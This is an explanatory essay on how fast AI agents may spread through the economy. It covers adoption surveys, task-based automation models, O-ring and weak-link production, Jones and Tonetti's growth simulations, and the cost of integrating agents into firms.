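# The last mile of automation and how fast AI agents spread through the economy

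## What it means for AI agents to spread, and which tasks they leave to people

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, to carry out a multi-step task with little direction from a person. The last mile of automation is the gap between a capable agent and one that does a whole job in daily use. It consists of the steps that still need a person once the rest are automated, called residual tasks, and the work of adapting the agent to a particular firm. Economists disagree about how much the last mile matters. Agents that can do nine-tenths of a job might spread through the economy in a few years, or the remaining tenth might hold them back for much longer.

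*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) splits a data scientist's job into five steps: defining the business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. In the paper's illustration, an AI system does the middle three steps, and nobody looks at its results before the report is drafted. The data scientist defines the question, checks the report and presents the findings. This split alone doesn't determine whether the firm would employ fewer data scientists, commission more analyses or change very little.

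### Capability, adoption, intensity and output

People often confuse four quantities when they talk about AI "spreading." Capability is what agents can do. Adoption is whether a firm or person uses them at all. Intensity of use is how much of an adopter's work is done with them. Output is how much more the economy produces as a result. Any one of these can rise a lot while the others barely change.

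*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests AI models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which took an expert seven hours on average. Other experts then compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which, and in 2025 they rated 47.6% of the best model's deliverables as good as the human's or better. Models have improved a great deal since, but the limits of the test still matter. It left out physical work, communication between people and, because every prompt came with its full context, the effort of finding out what the task is. Finding data, building an analysis and drafting a report are similar to GDPval tasks, but defining the question and presenting the findings are not, so a firm could learn little about those two steps even from a perfect score.

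Adoption figures depend on whom a survey asks and how it words the question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right because most firms are tiny, while the largest firms adopt AI most and employ most workers. Wording matters nearly as much. As Willison (2026) recounts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, about 12% of firms with 250 or more staff told the Census Bureau in September 2025 that they used AI in "producing goods or services". The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions" instead, and by February 2026 the figure was about 30%.

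The most recent Census figure for AI use is 25.0% of US establishments, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Yet more than half of businesses in payment data from Ramp, a corporate card company, were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, which probably explains part of the gap. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, raises the more basic problem that a yes-or-no question counts a business that needs AI to make what it sells the same as one that has only automated its customer service.

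Firms and workers use AI much less intensively than adoption rates suggest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 30% of people who use AI at work had not used it in the previous week. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked workers which of their main tasks they regularly used AI for, and called the result "widespread but shallow". Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, and none exceeded 70%. Exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do or speed up, accounted for between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the measure, so it is a rather poor guide to whether workers in an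 occupation use AI.

These surveys count any generative AI, including chatbots, and so overstate the spread of agents. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) gives a closer measure. In July 2026 Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed adults about ten work tasks, and 20% said AI now handled at least one that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. But AI doing all or nearly all of a task was uncommon, at 10% among workers who design software and below 7% for every other task.

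Output is the hardest of the four to see. In the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. They used it in 6.3% of all work hours and estimated that it saved 2.2% of total hours. Even if workers turned every saved hour into production, output would rise by only a little over 2%. A tool that every employee used daily would have the same effect if it saved each of them ten minutes in an eight-hour day. The savings are self-reported, and Epoch AI found that about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Lichtenberg concludes that AI so far looks more like a boom in capital spending than a revolution in productivity.

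### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists usually analyze automation with the task model, which treats a job or a product as a bundle of tasks. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the example of a smartphone. The tasks include designing the phone, making the chip and the battery, assembling the parts, controlling quality, managing the stock and selling the phone. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine does it at the lowest cost.

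A firm gives a task to a person or a machine depending on which costs less per unit. A person who earns w an hour and finishes n units in that hour costs w/n per unit, and a machine that costs r an hour and finishes m units costs r/m. If no machine can do the task, m is zero and the person keeps it whatever the wage. A person can also keep a task that a machine does well, because the person costs less. For example, a clerk who earns $20 an hour and enters 40 forms an hour costs 50 cents a form, so an agent that costs 60 cents a form will not get the work. These two reasons for a task to stay with people call for different remedies.

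The model also assumes that tasks complement one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Acemoglu and his coauthors set it below 1, which makes every task essential. Extra screens, for example, do not make up for missing batteries. They warn that the productivity gains from automation can be limited, and the clerk example shows one reason. If the agent's price falls to 45 cents, the firm hands over the whole task but gains only five cents a form. New machines also create new tasks, since people must program, maintain and service them.

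Demirer and colleagues think this picture leaves out the order of the work. When an agent performs several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, so a longer chain needs no more checking than a short one, though it is somewhat more likely to fail. Giving a middle step back to a person would break the chain and add another checkpoint. A firm may therefore let an agent do a step that a person does better, because the agent already does the steps on either side. For the same reason, agents are less useful in jobs where the steps that suit them alternate with steps that do not. In records of business processes, they found that AI performed fewer of the steps exposed to it when those steps were scattered, even when the total share of exposed steps was the same.

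### The time arithmetic

Suppose an agent takes over a share a of a job's hours and finishes that part instantly, while a person does the rest and also spends a share v of the original hours checking the agent's work. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + v)

For a 40-hour job the numbers come out like this:

| Share the agent takes over | Checking, as a share of the original hours | Hours left for the person | Speed-up |
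|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 20 | 2× |
| 90% | none | 4 | 10× |
| 90% | 10% | 8 | 5× |
| 99% | none | 0.4 | 100× |
| 99% | 10% | 4.4 | 9.1× |

An agent that does 90% of a job instantly makes the worker at most ten times faster, and at most five times faster if checking its work takes 10% of the original hours. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the part of a job that a tool cannot speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. Without any checking, an agent that does its 90% ten times faster than a person gives a speed-up of 5.3, and one that works a hundred times faster gives 9.2, still below the limit of ten. As the table's last row shows, moving from 90% to 99% of the job less than doubles the speed-up if checking takes as long as before.

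*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applied this reasoning to GDPval. OpenAI had announced that frontier models could do the benchmark's tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. Lijo calculated that the time experts needed to review the output limited the speed-up from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times, which means nearly two hours of review on a seven-hour task. Patwardhan and colleagues had themselves estimated a speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times once the expert also redid whatever failed. A better model moves the speed-up closer to 3.6 times, but exceeding that requires shorter reviews. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but this comparison also leaves out any time a person spends verifying the result.

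Lijo models checking as a search for errors, and in this model people spend less time checking as agents improve. If κ is the average time it takes to find an error, q the share of drafts with an error, and q† the error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), falling to zero once q is below q†. With κ at five minutes, halving the error rate saves about three and a half minutes of checking per draft, whether the agent errs in 40% of drafts or in 4%. In Lijo's example, an error that slips through takes ten hours to fix, and q† is about 0.85%. The exact formula depends on his assumptions about how people search, but the practical difficulty of finding out an agent's error rate does not. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, a firm would need to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors.

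Firms can save time by skipping the checking, but this can let errors through. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

### What stays with people

How large the remainder is depends on what is in it, and residual tasks come in several kinds.

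Some of the tasks left to people are physical. Software can order a blood test and interpret the result, but somebody has to draw the blood and pass on the tube. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarizes a worker survey in which nobody reported using AI to collect specimens from patients or to drive a truck.

Rare exceptions are harder to count. An agent might pay thousands of routine invoices and then receive one from a supplier that has just merged and changed its bank details. A fraudulent invoice would look much the same, so someone phones the supplier. Each kind of exception is rare, but there are many kinds, and the firm pays for a person who can handle them even on days when none comes up.

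People check the AI's work, as the data scientist does with the drafted report. This checking is common and often light. In the Epoch AI survey, workers used 66% of AI outputs with at most minor edits, though they left only 6% completely unchanged.

Legal responsibility can require a person's involvement even when the AI's answer is correct, as when a doctor must sign a prescription. Equitable Growth reports that AI is used much less for prescribing, among other tasks, than exposure scores predict. Medical secretaries, who handle sensitive records, use AI at a rate of 16.8%, compared with a predicted 61%. The report suggests privacy rules and the consequences of errors as explanations. These are plausible, but a survey of who uses AI cannot separate them from other causes, such as old software.

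Customers also want contact with a person in some services. Many diners still like to have a waiter, even though a screen can list the dishes. Only 7.6% of receptionists use AI, but this is weak evidence of what visitors prefer, since receptionists also open doors and sign for parcels.

Real steps often mix these kinds. The data scientist's opening conversation about the business question involves contact and also depends on unwritten knowledge. The kinds would disappear for different reasons. More reliable agents would reduce exceptions and checking, but removing a physical handover would take a robot or a new layout, and removing a signature would take a change in the law or in what an insurer will accept. Customers who want to deal with a person would have to change their minds, however good the agent became.

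### Three positions on the pace

Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic. The dispute is over which of its terms will move, and how soon.

One position is that the tasks agents cannot do determine how fast agents spread, because those tasks are essential and so limit what a firm gains from automating the rest. Economists speak of weak links, or of O-ring production when one bad step spoils the whole product.

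A competing view is that cost and reorganization determine how fast agents spread. On this view, firms will keep giving people work that agents can do until the savings cover the price of the agent and of rebuilding the workflow around it, which is the break-even point.

The most bullish position is that agents will spread fast once they are good enough, because the improvements that let them do most of a job will soon let them do the rest, as well as much of the work of installing them.

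## The view that the tasks left to people set the pace

How much the last tenth of a job matters depends on how the steps combine. If their values simply add up, an agent that does nine of ten equally valuable steps delivers nine-tenths of the total. Economists who expect the remaining tasks to set the pace of automation think that in most work, a missing or botched step also lowers the value of all the others.

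### One bad step

The oldest of these models has nothing to do with AI. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, wanted to explain why rich countries produce so much more than poor ones. He took the name from the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because of one kind. Kremer measures a worker's quality at a task, q, by the share of the product's full value that one can expect to remain after the worker has done it. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins the product one time in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

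E(y) = k^a × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where n is the number of tasks, k is capital, a sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone worked perfectly.

Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, small flaws compound. A product that takes ten tasks keeps about 90% of its full value if each task is done at a quality of 0.99, 60% at 0.95, and 35% at 0.90.

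Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good chef. This matters for agents because a firm can run as many copies of an agent as it likes. A hundred attempts at a step are little more useful than one unless somebody can pick out the good attempt, which is a form of checking.

A good firm also loses more than a bad firm when it uses a slightly inferior agent. Suppose a firm replaces a worker whose quality is 0.95 with an agent whose quality is 0.90. The firm loses 4.6% of the product's full value if its nine other tasks are done at a quality of 0.99, but only 0.7% if they are done at 0.80. Firms with the best staff therefore have the most reason to refuse an agent that is almost as good as a person, and the most reason to accept one that is better.

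In a variant of the model, workers do the tasks in sequence and can discard a spoiled item before anyone does more work on it. The most skilled workers then do the last tasks, where a mistake ruins more work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands after his assistants had prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure. A firm that trusts its people more than its agents would likewise put people at the end, like the data scientist who checks the drafted report and presents it.

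### Where the worker's time goes

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add machines to this kind of production. In their model, a product requires many tasks, and the qualities of those tasks multiply together. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks she does herself. When a machine takes over a task at a given quality, she spreads the same hours over fewer tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

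A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A job has ten tasks and the worker has ten hours. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and output is the product of the ten qualities. If she does everything herself, she spends an hour on each task and output is 1. If a machine takes one task, she has 1.11 hours for each of the other nine, and their qualities multiply to 2.58. Output is then 2.58 times the quality of the machine's work, so automation raises output once that quality exceeds 1/2.58, or about 0.39. The same calculation for later tasks gives the following.

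| Next task to automate | Worker's quality on each task she still does | Machine quality needed | Needed quality as a share of the worker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.39 | 39% |
| Third | 1.25 | 0.49 | 39% |
| Sixth | 2.00 | 0.82 | 41% |
| Eighth | 3.33 | 1.48 | 44% |
| Ninth | 5.00 | 2.50 | 50% |
| Last | 10.00 | 10.00 | 100% |

The machine quality needed rises mainly because the worker gets better at the tasks she keeps. Each task handed over gives her more time for the rest, so the next machine has to replace more careful work. For most of the job, the machine can still be less than half as good as she is, because the hours it frees improve everything else she does. When the machine takes the last task, she has no other tasks to spend the freed hours on, so it has to match what she can do with ten hours of undivided attention.

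A machine of quality 0.9 would take over only six tasks, and output would rise from 1 to about 21. These numbers depend on the assumption that ten hours spent on a task make it ten times as good as one hour would. If a task's quality grew only with the square root of the hours, the machine would need a quality of 0.62 to take over the first task and 3.2 to take over the last. The first task would then be harder to automate than under the original assumption and the last would be easier, though the last would still be the hardest of all the tasks.

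Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles, even when machine quality improves smoothly. Without a cost of automation, the firm in the example automates tasks one at a time, because each task needs a better machine than the one before. But suppose fitting the machine to each task costs two units of output. At a quality of 0.81, automating one task raises output by 1.1 units, which does not cover the cost. Automating four raises output by 8.2 units, more than the cost of 8, because each improvement multiplies the ones before it. So the firm automates nothing at a quality of 0.80 and four tasks at once at 0.81.

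### What happens to pay

In this model, partial automation can raise a worker's pay because it makes her remaining tasks more valuable. In the ten-task example, a little extra working time adds output at a rate of 1 unit an hour before automation and 8.3 after a machine of quality 0.9 takes over six tasks. If the machine took over all ten, her extra time would add nothing.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses radiologists as a real example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do more than read scans, whereas a self-driving car can take over all of an Uber driver's tasks and push the driver's wage down. The radiologists' record fits the model but doesn't show that the model explains it, since demand for scans could have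 grown for unrelated reasons and raised pay.

The raise is not certain either. In the example, a machine of quality 0.4 would take only one task, and the value of the worker's extra time would fall from 1 unit an hour to 0.93. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that workers can gain from automation, provided the machines are far better than people at the work they take over. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) adds that gains in pay may not last. In one of its illustrations, labor receives almost all the benefit at first, but the total wage bill then peaks and declines while output keeps rising. Once half of all tasks are automated, capital earns as much as labor.

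Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude that indices that add up a job's exposed tasks will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. If machines could do six of the tasks in the ten-task job, such an index would give it a score of 60%, which suggests that most of the job is about to disappear. But in the example the worker still works ten hours, on four tasks, and her time is worth much more than before.

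The argument depends on workers spending the hours that automation frees on the tasks where those hours are worth most, which they may not do. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, studies hourly workers who enjoy some of their tasks. A contract can set a minimum amount of paid time on a task, but it can't stop workers from spending more time on the tasks they enjoy. A firm may therefore automate an enjoyable task partly to keep workers from spending too long on it.

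### Weak links across an economy

Kremer describes a firm's production process, and Gans and Goldfarb describe a worker's job. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) made a related argument about AI and whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They drew on Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of activities whose productivity hardly improves to take up a growing share of spending. They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

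Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the idea. Leaving out the weights they give to tasks, total output Y depends on the amount Yᵢ of each task that people and machines get done:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the sum is negative, so tasks performed in huge quantities add almost nothing to the sum and scarce tasks dominate it. At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Two tasks at 10 units each give an output of 5. Raising one of them to 1,000 units gives 9.9, and making it unlimited gives only 10, because the other task, the weak link, is still at 10 units.

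This view therefore depends on whether σ is below 1, and by how much. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3 and offer two kinds of support.

The first is a large body of estimates of how easily capital replaces labor. A survey of these studies puts the average elasticity at 0.3, while recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for σ, which measures only how well one task makes up for another. The estimates also include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines when machines become cheaper, in addition to using more machinery in tasks that machines already do.

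Their other evidence is the income that owners of computers earn. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily stand in for other tasks, its share of spending would have kept rising. Instead, the share of income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. This supports a value below 1 but is not enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.7, which is a large difference, as the next calculation shows.

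### How much unlimited software is worth

Suppose AI could do some set of tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of output, Jones and Tonetti find that total output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Software is about 2% of US output. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.98⁻¹, or about 1.02, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. At σ = 0.3 the gain is under 1%. The table applies the formula to larger shares of output.

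| Share of output that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005× | 1.009× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| One-third | 1.11× | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Half | 1.19× | 1.35× | 2× | 8× |
| 95% | 2.1× | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

The σ = 0.5 column matches the speed-ups that Amdahl's law gives without checking. Below 0.5, the limit is lower. At σ = 0.3, unlimited machine work on 95% of the economy would raise output to less than four times its current level.

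Jones and Tonetti use the one-third row to represent all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labor receives about two-thirds of US income, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks. The gain is then a little under 20%. Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports a later calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and output rises by 19%, which matches the table's figure for σ = 0.2.

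These small numbers depend on the assumption that nothing else changed, which drops the people who used to do the cognitive work from the calculation instead of moving them to other tasks. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the same formula at σ = 0.3 would give a gain of about 48%. Office workers can't quickly retrain as electricians, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to the first years and the larger one to later decades. Both are far below what one might expect from free and unlimited cognitive work.

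### Automation and past growth

Jones and Tonetti also test their model on American economic history. Total factor productivity growth is growth that does not come from using more capital or labor. In their model, a firm hands a task to machines once they cost the same as people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit builds up afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task while people improve only slowly.

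They split productivity growth into a baseline and a boost from machines:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

For American private business since 1950, the baseline is about −0.1% a year, capital's share averages 0.35, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give growth of roughly 1.2% a year, which matches the measured rate. In this account, nearly all of the growth comes from machines improving faster than people.

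The model then freezes automation in 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical rate, but businesses cannot use them on any task that people still did in that year. This removes 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. The tasks machines already did become so cheap that improving them further adds little, and the tasks people still do limit growth. This is probably the best argument for the weak-link position. By this estimate, past growth came mostly from extending machines to more tasks. Agents that became ten times better at drafting reports but took on no new tasks would likewise add little to growth.

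The weakest part is the measurement of how many tasks businesses have automated. Government statistics do not record this, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. They call this a "heroic measurement". They estimate that the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

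The conclusion is sensitive to that rate. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the explanation would no longer hold. The 87% falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, where productivity would have declined without further automation. Freezing automation also removes much less growth in some industries: 28% in agriculture since 1950 and 20% in computer manufacturing since 1987.

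The main estimate has also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti wrote that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all of the growth. A month later, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a seminar they gave, put automation's contribution at "around half". The 87% figure comes from the March version, which still carries a warning that the numbers may change. All three estimates imply that automation is important, but none should be treated as precise.

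### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines make more automation worthwhile. They run the model twice.

In the slow scenario, AI continues the historical trend, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. US growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed constant.

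In the fast run, machines in every industry improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth begins at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is the point at which the equations diverge, so it is better read as very rapid growth than as a literal forecast. The run starts from a growth rate that the United States has not sustained in the last 150 years, when growth averaged about 2%, so it was not meant to fit the present.

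Jones and Tonetti summarize the difference with a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly the loop feeds itself:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial output growth

The slow run has an automation rate of 1.7% a year and the fast run 4%. With human improvement of 0.5% and initial growth of 3%, Φ is 0.95 in the slow run and about 2 in the fast one. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. In the slow run, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but it would take so long to get there that people alive today would notice little change. A lower σ makes Φ smaller, which is how weak links delay the acceleration.

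In one version of the model, machines never learn to do the last 3% of tasks, and in another they learn every task by a definite date. In the slow run, the two versions show no visible difference for the next 75 years. In the fast run, growth explodes before 2060 if machines learn every task, and otherwise eventually falls back to the pace at which people improve. So whether a few tasks will always need a person matters within a working lifetime only if the other tasks are automated quickly.

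These numbers have also changed. Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 as their baseline in slides from January 2026, then 0.3 in the March paper. Jones's May slides show almost the same slow path as in March but a steeper fast one, with growth of 4.7%, 7.3% and 13.0% at successive dates. Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), discusses a version with σ = 0.2 in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but Bayesian Investor disputes the weak-link assumption and expects at least 30% by then. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so other parts of the calibration must have changed. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to differing beliefs about weak links.

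The slow and fast runs differ because machines take over new tasks at different speeds. Jones and Tonetti base those speeds on history, not on anything known about AI agents. Jones thinks automating intelligence might speed up growth, but argues that most weak links must be removed before the large gains arrive.

### What weak links imply for adoption

These results limit how much an economy's output can gain from agents, but they are much less informative about when firms will start using them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper. The model therefore can't explain any delay between a useful agent and its widespread use, such as the time firms spend connecting it to old software or persuading a department to trust it.

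Computers show that a technology can spread widely without a matching rise in output. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Such weak links did not keep computers out of offices. As the price of computing collapsed, firms bought computers for almost every task the machines could do, while the economy grew at its usual 2% a year. AI agents could follow the same course, with nearly every firm using them for much of its cognitive work while total output rises by a fifth.

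The O-ring models have more to do with a firm's decision to adopt. A firm whose other steps are excellent has good reason to reject a mediocre agent, and a firm that does automate will stop once a worker concentrating on the remaining tasks does them better than the machine would. But in the ten-task example, the machine of quality 0.9 takes over six tasks, which would count as heavy use of agents in any survey. In this model, the tasks left to people limit how heavily a firm uses agents much more than whether it adopts them.

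*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the pace of automation when machines improve as they accumulate data. When tasks complement one another, firms direct more capital to the tasks where data are scarce, and automation keeps advancing. It is slow in the long run, however, because the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it would halve between year 10 and year 20 and then take until year 40 to halve again. The model therefore implies a long last mile without assuming that any task is beyond machines. This result is theoretical and depends on machines learning each task largely from data about that task. The last mile would be shorter for an agent that could carry skills over from one task to another.

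Other models point toward sudden change. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, starts from the fact that people learn from doing related tasks. An analyst who cleans her own data may notice things that help her interpret it. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, to stay good at the ones it can't. As a result, automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds much more, because it is then worth letting machines do the whole group.

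The cost of introducing AI can have a similar effect. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that because fitting AI into an existing organization is expensive, firms are more willing to pay for it when it can replace a whole job than when it can replace one task. Jobs with few tasks are therefore the most at risk. A two-task job could disappear as soon as an agent learned the second task, while a job with many tasks might change little for years if agents still couldn't do one of them.

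These jumps make the early record of adoption hard to interpret. In the ten-task example with a cost of two units per task, the firm would have automated nothing while machine quality doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. The next small improvement would have led it to automate four of the ten tasks at once.

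## The view that costs and reorganization set the pace

In the ten-task example, the machine could have raised output long before the firm began using it, but the gain did not cover the cost of fitting it to the work. Some economists expect many delays in automation to have similar causes. An agent may be able to do a task for years before a firm uses it for that work, because the savings are too small or the firm would have to reorganize first.

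### When an agent pays for itself

Giving a task to an agent saves money if

running cost + checking + redone failures + (integration cost ÷ number of tasks) < cost of a person

Integration cost is what the firm pays once to fit the agent to its data, software, rules and workflow. The other costs on the left recur with every task.

Suppose a person earning $40 an hour spends 30 minutes on a task, so the task costs $20. An agent does it for $1, and six minutes of checking adds $4. The agent fails one time in five, and having the person redo those tasks adds another $4 on average. The total is $9, so the firm saves $11 per task. If integration costs $110,000, the firm recovers that after 10,000 tasks. A firm with 100,000 such tasks a year would do that in about five weeks. A firm with 500 a year would need 20 years, and it will probably have replaced both the agent and the software around it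 by then.

| What changes | Saving per task | Tasks needed to recover integration | Time at 500 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $11 | 10,000 | 20 years |
| The agent runs for free | $12 | 9,167 | 18 years |
| Checking time and failures both halve | $15 | 7,333 | 15 years |
| The person earns $10 an hour | $2 | 55,000 | 110 years |
| Integration costs $11,000 | $11 | 1,000 | 2 years |

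Falling model prices would hardly help the small firm, because the agent's fee is its smallest cost. Better agents would help somewhat more, but only cheaper integration would make a real difference. If the wage were a quarter as high, the saving would fall by more than four-fifths, because the agent would still cost a dollar. Delivery robots face the same difficulty where couriers' wages are low.

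The rule leaves out two costs that can matter a lot. One is upkeep. If keeping the agent working as the firm's software changes costs $10,000 a year, the small firm loses money every year, because it saves only $5,500. The other is errors that the checker misses. If one task in a hundred goes wrong unnoticed and costs $500 to fix, the average saving per task drops from $11 to $6.

### Pricing computer vision task by task

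Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied a rule of this kind to the American economy outside farming. They chose computer vision, software that interprets images, because researchers already had good models of what it costs to build. From the Labor Department's list of job tasks, they picked 414 that mainly involve looking at something, such as checking products for defects. Then they asked people familiar with each job how accurate a worker has to be.

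They estimated how much data and computing it would take to train an existing vision model to the required accuracy. They added the engineers' pay, which they put at $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. A firm automates a task if five years of the system cost less than five years of the workers' time, with future costs discounted at 5% a year. They define the minimum viable scale as the volume of work at which the two costs are equal.

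In one example, a bakery has five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients is about 6% of their work, so a system that did all of it would save about $14,000 annually. Maintenance alone would cost about 17 times as much. On these figures, a bakery company would need roughly 220 bakers before the savings covered even the system's engineering costs.

Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of the pay for vision tasks across the economy goes to tasks that would be worth automating. About 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, but only 8% include one that the employer would gain from automating. Vision tasks are a small part of most of these jobs and account for 1.6% of all pay.

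It is reasonable to doubt the engineering costs, because they come from a single earlier project that wasn't a vision project. Changing any one cost assumption raised the share to 33% at most. In a "bare-bones" version, with free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, it rose to 49%. Even then the bakery is far from breaking even, because maintaining the system still costs $122,840 a year for the small team.

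The share of vision work worth automating rises slowly because the work is scattered over many small firms and many minor tasks. Some tasks would not be worth automating with a $1,000 system, while others would justify one costing more than $100 million. Each increase in the share therefore requires a much larger cut in cost than the one before. In simulations by Svanberg and colleagues, about half the vision work would be worth automating by 2026 if system costs fell by half every year. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

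Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, describes two phases. Firms first automate the work that is already profitable to automate, which could be disruptive, and then wait for costs to fall or for someone to find a way to share them. In the fastest of the cost simulations, automation at its peak removes 6–8% of pay for vision tasks a year. By comparison, about 11% of American private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019, though new jobs replaced most of them.

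The Brookings summary also claims more generally that developers could reach almost any level of performance at some price. On this view, agents usually "can't" do a task because nobody has found the necessary performance worth paying for, and better models just lower the price of a given level of performance. Many weak links would then be questions of cost, but not all, since no amount of training data gives an agent a doctor's legal authority to sign a prescription.

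### Spreading the cost over many firms

In the vision study, Svanberg and colleagues found that 23% of pay for vision tasks would be worth automating if each firm paid for its own system, and 88% if one system served every business in the country that had a given task. Most of the gain comes from sharing systems within an industry.

They doubted that this would happen quickly. A vendor would have to sell the system to thousands of firms, and they cited an estimate that as few as 20% of attempts to sell software to large businesses succeed. Firms may not want to hand over the images needed for training. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be no use for finding tumors in ultrasound scans. In their simulations, substantial automation came within a decade when a platform's reach grew by 20% a year, but took decades when it grew by 5% a year.

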